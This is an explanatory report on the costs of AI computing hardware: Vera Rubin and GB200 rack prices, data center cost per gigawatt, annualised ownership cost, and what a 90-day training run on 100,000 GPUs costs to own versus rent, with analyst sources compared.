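Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, costs $9.1 million, according to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. That is about $126,000 per GPU, nearly three times the GB200 figure. The 72 GPUs cost $55,000 each, or about $4 million together. Memory and storage cost another $3.2 million, slightly more than an entire GB200 rack.

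The $9.1 million is a forecast that depends heavily on memory prices. Bernstein expects the high-bandwidth memory in each GPU to rise from $16.60 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027, when Nvidia will be shipping the racks in volume. At historical prices, memory and storage would cost about $2 million, and the whole rack would cost $7.9 million. That is close to Morgan Stanley's estimate of $8 million, which Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

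Analysts disagree about who will pay for the increase. Bernstein thinks Nvidia will probably pass it on to customers. Chu and colleagues argued in February 2026 that Nvidia's size and long-term contracts would protect its customers from the worst of it. They estimated that Vera Rubin's capital cost per GPU would be about 45% above the GB300's, but expected to revise their memory prices upward. If a GB300 rack costs $4 million to $5 million, a 45% increase would put a Vera Rubin rack at roughly $6 million to $7 million.

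Mujtaba reports that Young Liu, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles these racks, also gave a price of $9.1 million. Liu was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate rather than independently confirming it, because his other figures also match Bernstein's, including the exact number of racks in a large data center.

| Rack | Source of the price | Per rack | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | SemiAnalysis | $3.1 million | $43,000 |
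| GB300 | HSBC | $3.0 million | $42,000 |
| GB300 | Reported Apple purchase | $3.7–4.0 million | $51,000–56,000 |
| GB300 | Small purchase orders | just under $5.0 million | $69,000 |
| GB300 | Tom's Hardware's source | $6.0–6.5 million | $83,000–90,000 |
| Vera Rubin | Morgan Stanley | about $8 million | $111,000 |
| Vera Rubin | Bernstein | $9.1 million | $126,000 |

Using $3.1 million for a data center full of Vera Rubin racks would therefore understate the cost of the racks by about two thirds.

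### Cost per unit of computing

A Vera Rubin rack can still be the cheaper way to buy computing, because it is much faster. Nvidia's "dense" speed ratings are more useful for checking this, because they exclude structured sparsity. This feature of recent Nvidia GPUs skips half of the calculations if half of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. It doubles the rated speed, but Chu and colleagues write that programmers mostly ignored it because forcing so many values to zero made models less accurate.

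Bernstein's comparison uses 720 PFLOPS in FP8 for a Blackwell rack and 2,520 for Vera Rubin, both with the doubling. The dense speeds are half as high:

- GB200: $3.1 million ÷ 360 PFLOPS = $8,600 per PFLOPS.
- Vera Rubin: $9.1 million ÷ 1,260 PFLOPS = $7,200 per PFLOPS.

The Vera Rubin rack costs almost three times as much as the GB200 rack, but its peak FP8 computing costs about 16% less per unit. At Morgan Stanley's $8 million, the saving would be 26%. Using the doubled speeds for both racks halves both unit costs and doesn't change the percentages. Comparing Vera Rubin's doubled speed with the GB200's dense speed would wrongly raise the saving from 16% to 58%, and the reverse would make Vera Rubin look 68% more expensive.

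The true saving may be somewhat larger than 16%. Bernstein's price includes about $200,000 of switches for the network between racks, which the GB200's $3.1 million leaves out. Vera Rubin also needs less building per unit of computing, because its rack is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 rack but draws about 1.7 times as much power (220 kW compared with 132 kW). If facility cost rises in proportion to power, Carpinelli and colleagues' $1.5 million for a GB200 rack becomes $2.5 million for a Vera Rubin rack. Including these facility costs increases the saving to about 28%.

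Whether Vera Rubin lowers a buyer's hardware cost per unit of computing depends on the number format the work uses. At these rack prices, it has to be about 2.9 times as fast as the GB200 to match it on that cost. Its peak speed in FP8 is 3.5 times as high. In 16-bit formats, which some training still uses, Chu and colleagues put its speed at only 1.6 times the GB200's, so the GB200 would be much cheaper per unit of computing.

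Vera Rubin's early training results are also less impressive than its FP8 ratings. In the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long machines take to train standard models, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. For Vera Rubin to be 2.9 times as fast as the GB200, the GB300 would have to be almost 1.5 times as fast as the GB200. The GB300's peak 4-bit speed is about 1.5 times the GB200's, but their FP8 ratings are about the same. Software will probably improve Vera Rubin's results, as it did the H100's, but so far the training results are weaker evidence of a lower cost per unit of computing than the ratings are.

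## From cost per GPU to the cost of a cluster and a training run

A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs costs about $5.4 billion to equip, but a 90-day training run on it costs its owner about $0.44 billion. A company renting the same GPUs for that run at a published hourly price would pay about $3 billion. Using the wrong figure can change a forecast by a factor of ten.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Companies usually describe large data centers by their power capacity, so forecasters often need a cost per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a typical US hyperscaler's site, filled with GB200 NVL72 racks and running on grid electricity, costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. That includes $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, construction and utility works.

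A rack's cost and power draw are enough to reconstruct the $26 billion. A rack draws up to 132 kW, and Epoch AI's database adds 14% for computing equipment outside the servers, which brings the total to about 150 kW. One gigawatt can supply about 6,650 racks, or 478,000 GPUs. At SemiAnalysis's all-in $3.9 million per rack, those racks cost $25.9 billion. This is a reconstruction rather than Epoch AI's published working, although Epoch AI does take its server and network costs from SemiAnalysis.

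Dividing the $12 billion among the same GPUs adds $25,000 per GPU, bringing the total to about $79,000 each. That is between the $75,000 and $82,000 estimates for a GPU with its share of the network and building.

Epoch AI uses the number 1.14 for two different ratios. In its database, 1.14 is the ratio of IT power to server power. In its cost model, it is the ratio of the whole site's energy use to the IT equipment's, which affects the electricity bill but not the number of racks in a gigawatt of IT power.

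Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a higher estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else. The later figure is probably lower because the units changed, not because prices fell. The $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power, without the extra 14%. Dividing it by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, with $26.3 billion for IT hardware and $12.3 billion for everything else. For a gigawatt of total facility power, including cooling, Epoch AI gave about $30 billion both times.

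Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, also depends on what the gigawatt includes. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,930 racks, so each accounts for 169 kW of the gigawatt. That is more than the 150 kW of IT power per rack, so Bernstein probably included some of the cooling. At Bernstein's price, Epoch AI's 6,650 racks would cost $39 billion, almost the same as Epoch AI's total.

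Nvidia's figure is much higher. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang said that a gigawatt site would cost $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. Bernstein suggested that he was looking ahead to more expensive generations of hardware, and Nvidia's later figures support this. On NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang put Nvidia's share at about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell and said that it was probably higher for Rubin. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress put it at $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin.

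Replacing Huang's $35 billion with Kress's $25 billion for Blackwell lowers his total to between $40 billion and $50 billion. The rest of the gap is harder to explain because Huang did not say what the other $15 billion to $25 billion would buy. A power plant could account for some of it, since Epoch AI assumes the site has none. Even $25 billion seems high for the GB200, as it is nearly all of Epoch AI's IT budget. Kress described it as Nvidia's revenue opportunity, so she may have assumed that customers buy all their networking from Nvidia. She may also have included the more expensive GB300.

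Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every generation of chip because the historical trend is almost flat. But at Bernstein's price, a Vera Rubin rack costs about $41,000 per kilowatt, compared with $23,000 for a GB200 rack, so $38 billion would probably be too low for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks.

### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

A training run uses a cluster for a few months of a life of several years. To find the run's share of the cost, an owner can first convert the purchase price into a yearly charge using the capital recovery factor:

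factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly discount rate, which represents the cost of tying up the money, and n is the equipment's life in years. Multiplying the purchase price by the factor gives the equal yearly payment that would repay the price with interest over that life, as with a mortgage. At a 9% discount rate, equipment that lasts five and a half years has a factor of 0.24, compared with 0.18 without interest.

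Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, which lasts longer. For one gigawatt, the yearly cost is roughly:

- IT equipment: $26 billion × 0.24 = $6.2 billion.
- Facility: $12 billion × 0.13 = $1.6 billion.
- Operating costs: $0.9 billion.

These add up to $8.7 billion, compared with Epoch AI's total of $8.5 billion. The difference comes from rounding and from land, which Epoch AI charges at a lower rate because land doesn't wear out.

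Electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the operating costs, assuming the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average and electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bernstein's estimate is higher, at $1.3 billion, because Bernstein assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and a constant full load. Even using Bernstein's figure would raise the yearly total by less than 10%.

The life of the IT equipment matters far more. Epoch AI's yearly total rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Older GPUs have held their value better than a three-year life would imply, even though Nvidia releases a faster generation almost every year. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, contract prices for the H100 rose from $1.45–2.00 an hour in December 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, more than three years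 after the chip's release. A shortage of newer GPUs could explain the rise, so the rise doesn't prove that the GB200 will last as long.

Dividing $8.5 billion by 478,000 GPUs and the 8,760 hours in a year gives $2.03 per GPU-hour. The three-year life gives about $3.10, and the seven-year life about $1.70. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* page puts the cost of ownership for a large hyperscaler at $1.86. This is only a partial check because Epoch AI's hardware costs also come from SemiAnalysis.

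A quicker method ignores interest and requires the computing equipment to pay for itself in three years. At $70,000 per GPU, plus 20% for operating costs, the owner needs to earn $28,000 a year from each GPU, or $3.20 an hour. The method excludes the building because it lasts much longer.

Much of the gap between $3.20 and $2.03 comes from the purchase price. The higher figure assumes $70,000 per GPU, or about $5 million per rack with its network. Using SemiAnalysis's $54,000 instead lowers it to about $2.50. The method suits a cautious investor who expects the GPUs to be worth little after three years, but it is less suitable for estimating what a run costs a hyperscaler that will keep using them after that.

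### What a 90-day run costs

One hundred thousand GPUs fill about 1,390 racks and need 210 MW of IT power. At $54,000 per GPU, the computing equipment costs $5.4 billion, and a share of Epoch AI's figure for facility cost adds $2.5 billion.

Running all 100,000 GPUs for 90 days takes 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million GPU-hours. At $2.03 each, the run costs $0.44 billion. Using the cluster's full $5.4 billion cost as the cost of training would overstate it about twelvefold, because the owner can use the cluster for other work afterward.

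Renting is more expensive, by an amount that depends on the contract. CoreWeave lists four GB200 GPUs at $55.08 an hour in December 2026, or $13.77 per GPU, which would make the run cost $3.0 billion. A year earlier, CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed four at $42.00 an hour, or $10.50 per GPU, which would have made the run cost $2.3 billion.

| Question | Cost used | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
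| How much does the computing equipment cost to buy? | $54,000 per GPU | $5.4 billion |
| How much does it cost with a new building? | $79,000 per GPU | $7.9 billion |
| How much does the run cost an owner? | $2.03 per GPU-hour | $0.44 billion |
| How much would it cost at SemiAnalysis's retail rate? | $4.00 per GPU-hour | $0.86 billion |
| How much would it cost at CoreWeave's list price? | $13.77 per GPU-hour | $3.0 billion |

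CoreWeave offers its list prices to customers who need extra GPUs without a long-term commitment. A company that wanted 100,000 GPUs would almost certainly negotiate, so $3.0 billion is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate of what a large AI developer pays.

But SemiAnalysis's $4.00 may be too low for a new contract. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the standalone B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, while SemiAnalysis's index for it was $3.68 in April. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the two sources may measure prices differently and CoreWeave sells B200 time at a spot price of about $5. Even so, old rental prices are a poor guide to the cost of a run that starts now.

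The owner's cost of $0.44 billion is also based on the cluster staying busy all year. If it stands idle for a fifth of the time, each useful GPU-hour costs about $2.50 and the run costs $0.55 billion. Spare and broken GPUs also raise the cost. With 11% of the GPUs out of use, as at Meta's Ohio cluster, the run would cost about $0.49 billion on 100,000 working GPUs.

### From GPU-hours to training computation

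Forecasters often know how much computation a model needed but not how many GPUs its developer used. They measure it in FLOP, the total number of floating-point calculations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the conversion:

computation = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the GPU's peak speed that training achieves. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. At the GB200's FP8 peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, the 216 million GPU-hours provide about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 30% utilization and 1.9 × 10²⁷ at 50%. If the developer trains in a 16-bit format, the peak is half as high, and 40% utilization provides about 0.8 × 10²⁷.

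The 71% in Epoch AI's data center model describes average electricity use. It can't substitute for this figure because a GPU can draw a lot of power while achieving a small fraction of its peak speed.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) runs the calculation in the other direction, dividing a model's computation by the GPU's peak speed and utilization to find the GPU-hours, then multiplying by an hourly price. Assuming full utilization would make a run of 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP appear to need only 65 million GPU-hours and cost $0.13 billion, less than a third of the real cost.

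Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results, uses the GPUs even less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume that a version of the H100 with slower connections reaches 5% to 20% utilization in reinforcement learning, compared with 15% to 35% in ordinary training. If the GB200 run spent 30 of its 90 days on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, its total would fall from 1.2 × 10²⁷ to about 0.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but its cost would stay at $0.44 billion. A model's computation alone is therefore becoming a weaker guide to its cost as developers do more reinforcement learning.

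### How the method developed

Epoch AI counts only part of the hardware's value toward the cost of a training run, a practice that goes back to Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the final training run cost only $40 million, including electricity.

Instead of choosing a lifetime, Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs lose value as newer chips offer more performance for the same money. At the historical rate of improvement, a GPU loses about 28% of its value in a year. For shorter periods they used a simple approximation:

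run's hardware cost = value per GPU at the start × GPU-years used × 0.32

The 100,000-GPU example uses about 24,700 GPU-years, so the formula gives a hardware cost of $0.43 billion for new GPUs at $54,000 each. Electricity adds about $0.03 billion. The total is close to the $0.44 billion from Epoch AI's newer model, but partly by coincidence, because Cottier and colleagues left out the building and the interest but wrote off the hardware faster. The methods diverge as the cluster ages. A run on year-old GPUs would have a hardware cost of only $0.31 billion under the 2024 formula, while the capital recovery factor gives the same annual cost throughout.

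Cottier and colleagues started from the price of a server and added 23% for the network between servers. Adding 23% to the $3.1 million price of a GB200 rack gives $3.8 million, close to SemiAnalysis's all-in figure of $3.9 million. The all-in figure already includes the network, so adding 23% to it would count the network twice and overstate the price of the 100,000-GPU cluster by about $1.2 billion.

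Cottier and colleagues considered their amortized cost estimates for GPU-trained models accurate to within a factor of three or four. They could check these estimates against reported costs for only two models, and both estimates were too low. For Meta's OPT-175B, they calculated $0.7 million, while the developers' log implied $1.98 million. For BLOOM, an openly developed language model, they calculated $0.8 million, while the actual cost was perhaps $1.2 million.

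Cloud rental prices gave a better estimate for OPT-175B but too high an estimate for BLOOM. Across all the models, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those from the amortized method. Cottier and colleagues preferred the amortized method for frontier models because their developers usually owned the hardware or had private rental deals.

Epoch AI's current data center model, which Cottier wrote with Amelia Michael, includes two of the costs missing from the 2024 method, the building and the cost of capital. For individual training runs, Epoch AI again uses hourly prices, but at market rates instead of list prices. Its analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending used $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, since OpenAI owned little computing hardware at the time.

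For the GPT-4.5 run, that analysis assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. Multiplying all the low values gives $0.13 billion, and all the high values $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the size and length of the run are at least as uncertain as the price of a GPU-hour.

### Experiments, failed runs and staff

Developers also spend money before the final run, when they test ideas on smaller models and some attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2. Applying that median to the GB200 example would raise the computing cost from $0.44 billion to about $1 billion.

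Denain and Wu found a much larger gap by comparing final training runs with companies' entire research computing budgets. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. At OpenAI's ratio, a company whose final runs cost $0.44 billion would spend about $4.6 billion on research computing.

The two sets of results differ partly because Cottier and colleagues estimated the work behind one model, while Denain and Wu also counted basic research, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The smaller multiplier suits pricing a particular model, and the larger one suits estimating a developer's budget. Neither multiplier is precise. Denain and Wu had data for only three companies, and the OpenAI figures came from press reports of investor documents that included projections.

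Staff can cost nearly as much as the computing. Across four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues attributed 29% to 49% of the development cost to research staff, including their equity. At those percentages, staff would add $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion to the example's $1 billion of computing. They warned against extrapolating the percentages to later models, and payroll need not grow as fast as hardware spending.

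Developers also pay for the computing that serves their customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The 90-day run on 100,000 GB200s would have cost less than 5% of that.
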